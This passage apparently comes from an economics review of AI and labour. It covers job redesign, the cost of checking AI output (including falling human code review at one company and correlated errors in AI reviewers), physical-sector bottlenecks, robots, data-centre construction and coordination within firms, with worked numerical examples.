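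Autor gave two more examples in a talk described in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*. The number of taxi drivers rose by 249% between 2000 and 2020 while their wages stagnated, which Autor attributed to automation that made the job easier to enter. Proofreaders became fewer but better paid as software took over spell-checking and they spent more time helping people write. Other factors also affected both jobs. Ride-hailing apps, for example, brought in many new passengers, so the taxi figures aren't enough to tell how much of the employment growth came from the lower skill requirement.

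Expertise also matters in the O-ring example, where the worker's income doubled because the firm paid the worker everything left after rent. A firm would do that only if it could not hire someone else for less. If almost anyone can learn the remaining tasks in a week, the worker's pay will stay close to what other easily learned jobs pay, however productive the job has become.

Workers in the same occupation can fare differently too. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) model workers who are good at different tasks and find that changes in what a job involves have large and uneven effects on earnings. For example, a lawyer who was mainly good at document review loses more from automated review than one who was mainly good with clients.

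### Why firms may stop short of full automation

In the models discussed so far, a machine either does a task or doesn't. Li and colleagues, some of whom work at IBM, instead model a firm that chooses how accurate its AI should be. AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power, but each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. A firm may therefore buy a fairly accurate model and pay people to handle what it gets wrong.

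A made-up case shows the trade-off. Suppose a task costs a firm $100,000 a year in wages, and AI that leaves a fraction e of the work to people costs $1,000/e a year. The total cost is

100,000 × e + 1,000/e,

which is lowest when e is 0.1. The firm then spends $10,000 on AI and $10,000 on people. Reducing the human share to 1% would cost $101,000 in total, more than using no AI at all. If a hundred firms share the same system, however, the cheapest human share is 1%, and each firm pays only $2,000.

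Li and colleagues estimated the trade-off for computer vision, using data on 420 tasks in 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 experts on the accuracy each task requires. For firms that build their own systems, it was worth automating work that accounted for about 11% of the wages paid for these tasks, mostly by automating part of a task. The share rose sharply when the whole economy could use one system, and the firms that adopted AI then usually automated most of the task.

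The paper argues that partial automation is often permanent rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Its cost curve supports this at any given price of AI, but in the made-up case, the human share falls in proportion to the square root of the price. If AI became 13 times cheaper every year, as Epoch's estimate for a fixed level of performance suggests, the share would fall from 10% to 2.8% after one year and to 0.8% after two. Some human work would always remain, but it would soon be too little to fill a job.

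### Redesigning the job or replacing the worker

All these results about a single job assume that the same person has to do all the remaining tasks. Firms can divide the work differently, and in the five-task example they would have a strong reason to. Five workers who each spent a whole day on one task would together produce an output of 1, or 0.2 each, which is 625 times the output of a worker who does all five tasks. The model assumes that the tasks can't be separated but doesn't explain why.

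In Demirer and colleagues' model, the time it takes to hand work over is a reason to give one worker several tasks. They assume that a worker's wage depends on all the skills the job requires, even when the worker is using only one of them. Suppose three tasks require skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours, and the hourly wage is the sum of the skills a job requires. One worker who does everything costs 6 × 5 = 30, while three specialists cost 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. If the first specialist needs 3 hours to hand over the work and the second needs half an hour, the three cost 18.5. It is then cheapest to have one person do the first two tasks and another do the third, for a total of 18.

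AI can change that plan without doing any of the tasks. If AI halves the handover times, perhaps by summarising what the last person did, three specialists cost 13.75 and the two-person plan costs 17, so the firm splits the broader job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reviews the research on changes like this. Better AI can also make jobs broader, for example by reducing the skill that some tasks require.

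Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to separate its tasks, because employers pay for jobs, not tasks. Princeton BCF's notes on a talk that covered their work list three things that hold tasks together: the need to coordinate actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that can only be measured jointly. The talk gave the example of radiologists as a strong bundle, since they read scans, talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases.

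A strong bundle may protect one job at the expense of another. According to Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, automation can preserve the more expert job while eliminating a less expert one whose workers used to do the automated task. If AI reviews documents, for example, a law firm may keep its lawyers and stop hiring paralegals. A study of only the lawyers would show AI helping people do their work and leave out the lost paralegal jobs.

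The firm could also do without a worker altogether. In the five-task example, only a perfect machine could match a person who spent all day on the last task. But that compares the quality of a single product, and a firm can also sell many worse ones. Suppose each machine costs $10 a day, firms can run all five tasks with machines, and customers would accept ten products of quality 0.1 in place of one of quality 1. Competition from firms without workers then limits the price of the product, and so the wage that anyone can earn by making it:

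| Machine quality | Highest daily wage |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1,943 |
| 0.2 | $283 |
| 0.5 | $60 |
| 0.9 | $16 |
| 1 | $10 |

As quality rises from 0.2 to 0.5, a worker's maximum output with machines rises 31-fold, but the highest wage falls by nearly four-fifths because the product becomes so cheap. Gans similarly argues that better automation can make the remaining worker more valuable but also improves the firm's option of employing no one.

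The limit on wages disappears if machines can't do one of the tasks at all, or if customers won't accept several poor products in place of a good one. A patient would not agree to ten bad operations instead of one good one, so a surgeon's wage could keep rising as machines improved. A shop that needs thousands of product descriptions might well accept rougher ones at a much lower price, so being good at the last task would do little to protect the people who write them.

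## Checking what machines produce

Verification means establishing whether a finished piece of work is good enough to rely on. Unlike judgment, it takes the standard as given. For example, a shop that publishes thousands of rough, machine-written product descriptions still has to check that none of them promises something the product can't do.

Checking a machine's work saves time only when it is quicker than doing the task again. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people several minutes, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes seconds. The surest way to check the total of a long column of figures is to add it up again, so a person who checks a machine's total that way saves no time. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work, one person with a free and instant machine can produce at most four times as much as before. Producing more than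 that requires checking faster or checking less.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, take this as a sign that human time for checking will hold back growth once intelligence is cheap. A manager who can check one AI agent's work may not have time to check the work of a hundred.

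Their model lines up tasks from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1) and gives each one two costs:

cost to automate = i/K

cost to verify = w × t(i)/S

K is computing power combined with accumulated knowledge, w is the checker's wage, S is the checker's experience, and t(i) is the time before a mistake comes to light. That time is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running and years for a bad venture-capital investment. Waiting counts as a cost because whoever vouches for the work is responsible for it in the meantime. An experienced checker can often foresee the outcome, which shortens the wait.

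A firm automates a task if a machine costs less than the wage, and it can afford to check the task if verification costs less than a budget B. These two tests produce four regimes:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone (short pieces of code) | Runaway risk zone (corporate strategy) |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone (mending a leaking pipe) | Pure tacit zone (winning a foreign government's trust) |

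More computing power increases the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply. The share that people can afford to check grows only if checkers gain experience, mistakes surface sooner or firms raise their budgets. Catalini and colleagues expect the first share to grow much faster, because firms can buy chips but people need years to gain experience. They call the difference between the two shares the "measurability gap".

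They also expect firms to use agents in the runaway risk zone instead of waiting for checkers. The harmful part of this unverified output is

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L,

where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely agents follow what people intended. Suppose agents do 100 units of work, people can verify 40% of it and τ is 0.9. Then X is 6. If agents do ten times as much and the verifiable share halves, X rises to 80. It would be only 8 if τ had meanwhile improved to 0.99, so the prediction depends on how fast AI systems become more trustworthy as well as on checking.

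In the model, X uses up resources that people could have consumed or invested, but the work looks fine until the mistakes surface. Catalini and colleagues compare this with the stock market's flash crash of 2010 and with the property company Zillow, whose pricing algorithm overvalued houses until the scheme collapsed in 2021. These cases show that automated systems can hide losses for a while, but they don't show how large X is today, and the researchers don't estimate it.

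The paper calls verification "the ultimate weak link", but its production function doesn't make it one. The function combines work that needs human oversight, N, with routine work by people and verified agents, M, as N^(1−α) × M^α, so the elasticity of substitution σ between them is one. If α is 0.5 and N stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in M raises the total tenfold, and the total has no ceiling. Verification would be a bottleneck only if σ were below one.

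### Where checkers come from

Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation reduces the future supply of checkers, because people learn to check work by first doing it. Zhang's model of the broken job ladder made a similar point about senior staff in general. Here the loss of experience feeds back into the cost of verification. In the simplest version, experience grows with the share of time people spend on routine work (T) or deliberate practice (P), and a fraction d of it fades each year. It settles at

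S = (T + P)/d.

Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work, do no deliberate practice and lose a tenth of their experience a year. Then S is 4. Let the wage and the checking budget both be 1, and let mistakes on task i take 5 × i years to surface. People can then afford to check any task with 5 × i below S. As AI takes over tasks, routine work shrinks in proportion.

| Tasks AI does | Experience S | Tasks people can afford to check | Automated and checkable | Automated but not checkable | Same, if S stayed at 4 |
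|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 56% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| 70% | 1.2 | 24% | 24% | 46% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 8% | 8% | 82% | 10% |

The loss of training accounts for nearly all the uncheckable work in this example. To keep S at 4 with 90% of tasks automated, people would have to spend 36% of their time practising work that machines already do.

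The equation leaves out what people learn by checking. An editor who reads a hundred drafts a week learns something about writing, even if less than by writing them. If people learned half as much from an hour of checking as from an hour of doing the work, experience would fall far more slowly than in the table.

The model also holds the wage of checkers fixed. Elsewhere in the paper, pay rises more than proportionally with experience, and under that assumption the result reverses. If a checker with four times the experience costs eight times as much per hour and needs a quarter of the time, each check costs twice as much. Less experienced checkers would then be cheaper, though presumably worse at the job. Both effects may be real, but the paper doesn't combine them.

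MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the research, suggests that people could also use AI to train as checkers, compressing years of experience into months of simulated practice. Catalini and colleagues accept this but point out that a machine can learn any task that a computer can simulate perfectly. Simulated practice therefore helps least with the unusual cases that most need a human checker.

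Each correction an expert makes can also become training data for the next system. The paper calls this the "codifier's curse" and presents it as a threat to experts' pay, but it also makes a lasting shortage of checkers less likely, at least for mistakes that people have already caught many times.

### Software at one company

Programming is the best place to look for a shortage of checking, because AI already writes much of the code and companies record who reviewed it. Developers submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues traditionally read before anyone merges it into the product. If the change causes trouble, someone can revert (undo) it.

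He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers' average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

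To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated a 1.46-fold gain at April 2026 levels of use. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at about the same time, so they could not tell whether AI caused it.

Checking by people did not keep up:

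| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (start = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (start = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an automated system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without human review rose roughly ninefold. This matches Catalini and colleagues' prediction that firms will go ahead without human checks when checkers are scarce. The predicted damage did not show up. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

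Flat reverts are weak evidence that quality held up, because people revert only the faults they notice, and they were looking less closely. He and colleagues say that their measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. But reverts could also have stayed flat for harmless reasons. Human reviewers may never have caught many faults, the automated reviewers may have caught as many as people did, or the AI's code may have been good enough to need less review. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because automated review reached the whole company at once.

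The company paid for AI tools without limits, so its experience may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. It reports that the human review rate for changes without traces of AI held steady at about 80%. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors account for most of it.

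### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before most people had such tools. Adopting every generation of tools raised commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases (packaged versions that users can install) by 30%.

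The gains shrink at almost every step towards a finished product. The table shows the measured effects of autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a developer types, and of agents that write code under supervision. The middle column comes from the researchers' fitted model.

| | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Supervised agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | | +741% |
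| Files | +51% | +55% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

In the model, each step combines the output of the step before with human effort, which stays fixed. If the earlier output grows by a factor A, the next step's output grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The exponents correspond to σ = 0.25, a strong complementarity, and 0.75 is the weight on the earlier output. With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5%, compared with 9% for autocomplete in the model. Supervised agents did better, which the researchers attribute to their help with both writing code and the later steps.

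This is the most direct evidence so far that σ between AI's work and the human work that follows it is below one. The calibration rests on five numbers, and Demirer and colleagues call it suggestive. It also doesn't isolate checking, because the human effort at each step includes design, coordination and deciding when a product is ready, as well as reviewing code. Some projects may have put more into each release instead of releasing more often, in which case the number of releases understates the gain.

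In the model, AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it. But at the company He and colleagues studied, almost a third of pull requests had no human reviewer by the end of the study period. A firm can therefore get past the bottleneck by checking less, though quality may suffer.

The changes in app stores are even harder to attribute to checking. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. Downloads of new apps from Google's Android and Chrome stores did not rise either. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months went from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the new apps are poor, perhaps because nobody tested them properly, or whether people have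 only so much time for apps, in which case more checking would not help.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is far easier to check than corporate strategy. Catalini and colleagues list proofs among the tasks where people can safely use AI without understanding how it reached the answer. Mathematicians and AI systems can write proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step.

In Lean, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small core program accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A mistaken argument fails even if it would persuade a human reader. The checker also shares no training data with an AI that wrote the proof, so it doesn't inherit the AI's mistakes.

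People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. If a statement meant for all whole numbers accidentally covered only the even ones, Lean could accept a flawless proof of a weaker theorem. But a reader needs to examine only the statement, its definitions and the assumptions, not the steps of the proof. A proof ten times as long takes the computer longer to check but adds almost nothing to the reader's work. In the cost formula, t is now the time the program takes to run.

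Proofs of this kind show that verification need not become scarcer as machines do more. But a proof requires an exact statement of success, which most work lacks. A test of a payroll program tries some inputs, while a proof would cover them all, but someone would first have to write down exactly what the program should do in every case. No such statement exists for a product description or a merger.

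Once a check becomes mechanical, such as passing an automated test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution rather than human verification. This protects their theory, but it makes verification impossible to automate by definition, since the term covers only what machines can't yet check. They could still be wrong that this remainder will stay large as more kinds of work acquire mechanical checks.

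### AI as the checker

The main objection to this account is that AI can do the checking. Even where no exact standard exists, a second AI system can look for faults in a contract or a piece of code, and its price falls along with the price of the first. In Catalini and colleagues' own formula, the cost of verification is then the lower of the human cost and the computing cost, and the computing cost falls towards zero.

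They reply that the two systems share blind spots because both learned from similar data. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 10% of tasks, one in five of those mistakes is of a kind that no similar system will notice, and each check misses a fifth of the rest. The table shows the share of tasks that still contain a mistake.

| Number of AI checks | With shared blind spots | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 2% |
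| 2 | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.003% |

When checkers share blind spots, more checks of the same kind cannot reduce errors below 2%, but a checker with different weaknesses could still remove most of the remaining errors. That checker might be a person, a model trained on different data, or a program that runs the code. The objection to AI checking is therefore strongest when a firm uses several copies of one model.

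The actual size of the shared part matters more than the principle. Catalini and colleagues assume a heavy penalty for shared errors but do not estimate it. The nearest field evidence comes from He and colleagues, who found that the revert rate stayed flat at a company where automated review replaced some human review. They note that researchers have only begun to evaluate AI reviewers. The flat rate could mean that the AI reviewers are good or that nobody has yet found the faults they missed. A better test would plant known faults in code and compare how many AI and human reviewers find.

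Liability is the other part of the reply. A firm that pays for only part of the harm its mistakes cause will spend too little on checking. Suppose unchecked AI work causes $100 of expected harm per task. A human check costs $30 and catches everything, while an AI check costs $1 and catches 60% of the harm. The firm's cost per task, including the harm it pays for, is:

| Share of harm the firm pays for | No check | AI check | Human check |
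|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $50 | $21 | $30 |
| All | $100 | $41 | $30 |

Without an AI check, a firm that pays for half the harm would buy the human check. When the cheaper AI check is available, the firm switches to it, and expected harm rises from zero to $40 a task. A firm that pays for all the harm keeps the human check. But if the AI check caught more than 71% of the harm, it would be the better choice for everyone, and liability would give no reason to keep the human checker.

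Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability, compulsory insurance and tamper-evident cryptographic records of how AI systems produced their work. (Catalini helped create the digital currency Diem, according to Murray's MIT Sloan article *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*.) They expect AI companies to start selling guaranteed results, with the seller paying if the work is wrong. This requires good records of past mistakes and enough money to cover failures, so firms with both could earn much of the income from verification, even if they employ few checkers.

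## Physical work

In Catalini and colleagues' model, mending a leaking pipe is easy to check but expensive to automate. AI may find the leak in seconds, but someone still has to open the wall and replace the pipe. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu, both at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that work like this will limit what cheap intelligence can do.

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers work that people can do virtually, and a physical sector, which covers work that needs a body in a particular place. Surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching therefore count as physical, however much thought they take.

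They expect AI to replace people in the intelligence sector first because its price falls so much faster. By their figures, the price of AI halves about every six months, while US firms' capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, a fall of roughly 5% a year. (The source is an investment firm's 2021 report, so the 2025 price is a forecast.)

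### An operating theatre

Suppose a hospital has one operating theatre, open eight hours a day. Each operation takes 90 minutes, plus 30 for cleaning and anaesthesia and 40 lost to late starts and gaps in the schedule. The surgeons therefore do three operations a day. One in ten repeats an earlier operation that failed, so they treat an average of 2.7 new patients a day.

AI could fill the gaps in the schedule and plan each operation so well that none fails. The hospital would then treat four patients a day, 48% more than before. Further improvements in AI would add no more patients, because the theatre would already be busy all day. A second theatre with its own team would add four patients a day instead of 2.7, so better planning would make physical inputs more valuable.

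### Why returns to intelligence level off

The model applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. Output Y depends on physical output P and intelligence output I:

Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

P = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L_P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

I = (a^(1−μ) × A^μ + (1 − a)^(1−μ) × L_I^μ)^(θ/μ)

K is physical capital, A is AI capital, L_P and L_I are the numbers of workers in the physical and intelligence sectors, and a is the share of intelligence tasks that AI does. The weight τ sets the importance of the physical sector, and α sets the importance of physical capital within it. As before, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. The exponent μ is the counterpart of ρ for intelligence tasks, and θ measures how nearly intelligence output grows in proportion to its inputs. The third equation comes from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which applied it to every task in the economy.

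The two sectors are gross complements, so physical work is a weak link. As AI grows, output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) × P, which depends only on physical output.

AI capital can grow a great deal before this ceiling matters much. At the baseline values below, once AI does every intelligence task, doubling AI capital raises the wage by 69% and doubling physical capital raises it by 35%. After AI capital has grown a thousandfold, doubling it raises the wage by only 1%, while doubling physical capital raises it by 98%.

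Kording and Marinescu offer evidence that returns to intelligence level off in practice. Research productivity has fallen by 8–10% a year, information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth at its peak, and very high IQ does not bring proportionate success. This evidence fits the model but does not show that a shortage of physical inputs is the cause. Research could be slowing because the easy discoveries are gone, for example, and IQ studies compare people with one another, not with machines.

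### Why wages rise and then fall

The automation simulation holds both kinds of capital fixed while AI takes over a growing share of intelligence tasks. The number of workers is set to 1, and workers move between sectors until both pay the same wage.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| σ between the two sectors | 0.6 | capital and labour in US manufacturing |
| σ between physical capital and labour | 0.6 | the same estimates |
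| σ between intelligence tasks | 2.2 | substitution between similar goods |
| θ | 0.94 | professional services firms |
| Physical capital K | 1.38 | 4.6 per worker, with 30% of workers in physical jobs |
| AI capital A | 9 | chosen to make AI abundant |
| τ and α | 0.2 and 0.7 | chosen to show wages rising and then falling |

Solving the equations at these values gives:

| Intelligence tasks that AI does | Workers in the physical sector | Output | Wage |
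|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 14% | 48% | 2.34 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.97 | 0.87 |
| 60% | 77% | 3.71 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 93% | 4.22 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 100% | 4.35 | 0.70 |

Because the two values of σ in the first two rows of the calibration are equal, the wage has a simple formula:

wage = τ(1 − α) × (Y/s)^(1 − ρ),

where s is the share of workers in the physical sector. The wage rises when output grows faster than the physical workforce and falls when it grows more slowly. Between 0% and 14% automation, output more than triples while the physical workforce grows about 2.6-fold, so the wage rises. Between 60% and 100%, output grows by 17% and the physical workforce by 30%, so the wage falls. In Penn Today, Marinescu compared this crowding to having more and more drivers for the same number of cars.

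Automation always raises output in the model, so the wage can fall only if s rises, meaning that the intelligence sector's share of employment shrinks. The wage does not always fall when this happens. In the first two rows, it rose even though the physical workforce grew. Kording and Marinescu suggest watching the intelligence sector's share as an early warning. They think it may not have fallen yet, because Hampole and colleagues found that firms without AI had grown less, which reduced the share of physical jobs such as food preparation.

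The model measures the wage in units of output, so it already accounts for AI making products cheaper. A reader of Kording's blog had objected that a wage curve would miss this effect.

The turning point is much less certain than the mechanism. According to Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, Marinescu told Business Insider that wage growth may slow once AI does about a third of cognitive tasks. That matches the peak in the table, but the two researchers chose the values of τ and α to produce a peak. If τ is 0.35 instead of 0.2, the wage rises all the way to full automation.

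The baseline also fits current employment poorly. The researchers estimate that computers had automated around 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018. At that level of automation, the model predicts that 48% of workers are in the physical sector, compared with the 30% used to set the capital stock. The 30% is probably too low, because it counts only people whose jobs require them to use their feet or legs and so may leave out many teachers. Manual occupations, a broader category, employ 44%.

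### How easily one sector replaces the other

The wage at full automation depends heavily on σ between the two sectors. The last column assumes that AI capital then grows a thousandfold, which takes five years if it doubles every six months.

| σ between sectors | Wage with no automation | Wage at full automation | Output at full automation | Wage after a thousandfold rise in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
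| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 5.3 | 65 |

A higher σ is worse for workers while AI is taking over tasks, because customers can easily switch from physical services to virtual ones. It is better for them later, because output depends less on the fixed physical inputs. With σ above one, there is no ceiling. In a simulation with σ at 1.33 and AI capital doubling every two years, the wage fell before full automation and then slowly recovered. With σ at 0.6, the wage never fell, even though AI grew just as slowly.

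Kording acknowledged in *Intelligence saturation* that nobody has measured this elasticity directly. The value of 0.6 is based on the assumption that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles the intelligence input. That assumption is doubtful for manufacturing, where many workers assemble things by hand.

The right value of σ is hard to guess in medicine, for example. A drug that made an operation unnecessary would let intelligence replace physical work instead of speeding it up, and AI might find many such drugs. But each would still need trials on patients, and Kording counts trial participants among the slow-growing physical inputs. σ for surgery may be close to zero over one year and could be well above one over thirty years.

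### Robots

The main objection to the model is that AI could also automate physical work. A reader of the blog post argued that robots may be limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, in which case better AI would improve them almost as quickly as it improves software. Workers who moved to the physical sector would then face automation there too.

Robot prices support the reader's view more than they support the model. An arm that costs $20,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for five years costs $1 an hour, while the average US construction worker earned about $30 an hour in 2023. Yet US manual occupations still employed about 66 million people that year, so the price of the arm can't be the main barrier. Installation, tools and programming can cost far more than the arm, and many physical tasks vary too much for a robot that repeats fixed movements. Better AI should help with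 that variation.

So far AI has not produced a jump in factory robots. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), counted more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. The federation expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% growth a year, and says AI is making robots more capable and cheaper to deploy. Sales of professional service robots grew faster, by 24% to almost 250,000, according to a separate release (IFR, 2026). Nearly half of these were for transport and logistics.

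Humanoid robots are the exception, although the counts disagree:

- Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, gives a figure of 22,000 for the first half of 2026.
- Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, cites nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC.
- Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports an industry body's count of more than 40,000 from China alone.

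Humanoid robot prices have also dropped sharply, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China's humanoid robot shipments from 28,000 to 50,000.

These numbers are tiny next to 66 million workers. If factories make 50,000 humanoids in 2026, each doing the work of one person, and production doubles every year, the total passes 66 million in 2036. If production instead grows at IDC's rate, more than fivefold a year, the total gets there in 2031, but factories would have to make 40 million robots in 2030 alone. Both dates are probably too early, because manufacturers were still testing humanoids on trial factory lines in August 2026, and few yet do a worker's whole job. The physical sector could therefore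 remain a refuge for workers for some years, even if the reader is right about AI.

Kording and Marinescu reply that the model still applies if robots spread. They would redefine the physical sector as a "human domain" of tasks machines can't do profitably, and the intelligence sector as everything else. The equations stay the same, but workers fare worse because the human domain would be a smaller part of the economy. If τ is 0.1 instead of 0.2, going from no automation to full automation lowers the wage by 25% instead of raising it by 8%. If machines could do everything, the wage would fall to zero, but Kording and Marinescu consider this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and governments may regulate them.

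### Building data centres

Expanding AI capital also requires physical work, such as pouring concrete and laying cable, which the model leaves out. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction jobs exposed to data centres have risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction employment. The June estimate was 212,000.

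The increase is large relative to the roughly 6.2 million construction and extraction workers the US had in 2023. It is good evidence that AI investment raises demand for physical work, but it does not show office workers moving into that work, which the model also predicts. Some of the builders probably came from other projects. *Data centers dominate construction's latest economic reports* (Obando, 2026) describes strong data-centre building alongside weak private construction elsewhere. *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026), from the US home builders' association NAHB, reports that construction job openings fell in August while data-centre construction was 46% higher than a year earlier.

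Sen (2026) found in *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market* that essentially all net job growth in construction and manufacturing came from four industries tied to data centres, utilities and related infrastructure.

Most data centre construction jobs end when the building opens. According to *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026), a data centre that needs thousands of construction workers may employ fewer than a tenth as many once it is running. Construction employment therefore depends on how much capacity companies add each year. If they added the same amount every year, construction employment would stop growing even as AI capacity continued to rise.

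## Coordination within firms

A data centre needs people to pour concrete and lay cable, and it also needs someone to make sure the concrete has set before the electricians arrive. As a project grows, more of everyone's time goes on arrangements like these. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built a model in which this burden limits the size of firms, and asked what would happen if AI systems escaped it. (All three work at Google DeepMind.)

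They separate two abilities. Competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination governs how output per worker changes as the firm grows. In their main example,

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1),

where m is the number of people and AI copies in the firm, L is their competence and c is their average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last factor combines what workers gain from colleagues with the attention that colleagues take up. If c is below one, this factor shrinks as the firm grows, and output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. If c is above one, a larger firm always produces more per worker. The table gives output per worker as a multiple of L.

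| Firm size | c = 0.75 | c = 0.95 | c = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 2.32 | 2.48 |
| 6 | 2.76 | 4.07 | 4.94 |
| 100 | 1.78 | 4.49 | 7.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 4.07 | 8.11 |

### Coders, writers and coordinators

The example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with the opposite scores. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, so the weaker skill limits it. A coder or writer alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each has a competence of 5. Both groups have a coordination of 0.75, which makes six the best firm size.

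If a unit of output sells for 0.3, each coder in a firm of six coders earns 1.49. When coders and writers form mixed firms, each earns 4.13, with no change in anyone's skills. The gain is this large because the model combines the two skills with a harmonic mean, which sets the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.5. With an elasticity of 2, a coder alone would score 4 and a mixed team 5, so pay would rise by only 25%.

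Imas and colleagues then add two coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but have a coordination of 0.97. Working alone, a coordinator would earn 0.70, the least of anyone, and a test of individual skill would rank the coordinators last. But two firms of seven, each with one coordinator, produce 182.0 in total, compared with 165.3 from two firms of six specialists. Output per member falls from 13.8 to 13.0, yet each coordinator adds about 8.3 to the total and earns 2.41.

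### Four kinds of AI

Firms in the example can also run any number of AI copies at a cost of 1 each. They sell to a large market, which buys any amount at 0.3, and to a niche market, which wants at most 200 units. People who don't work for a firm get 0.25. Imas and colleagues distinguish four regimes:

| | AI task skills | AI coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People employed |
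|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 13 |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

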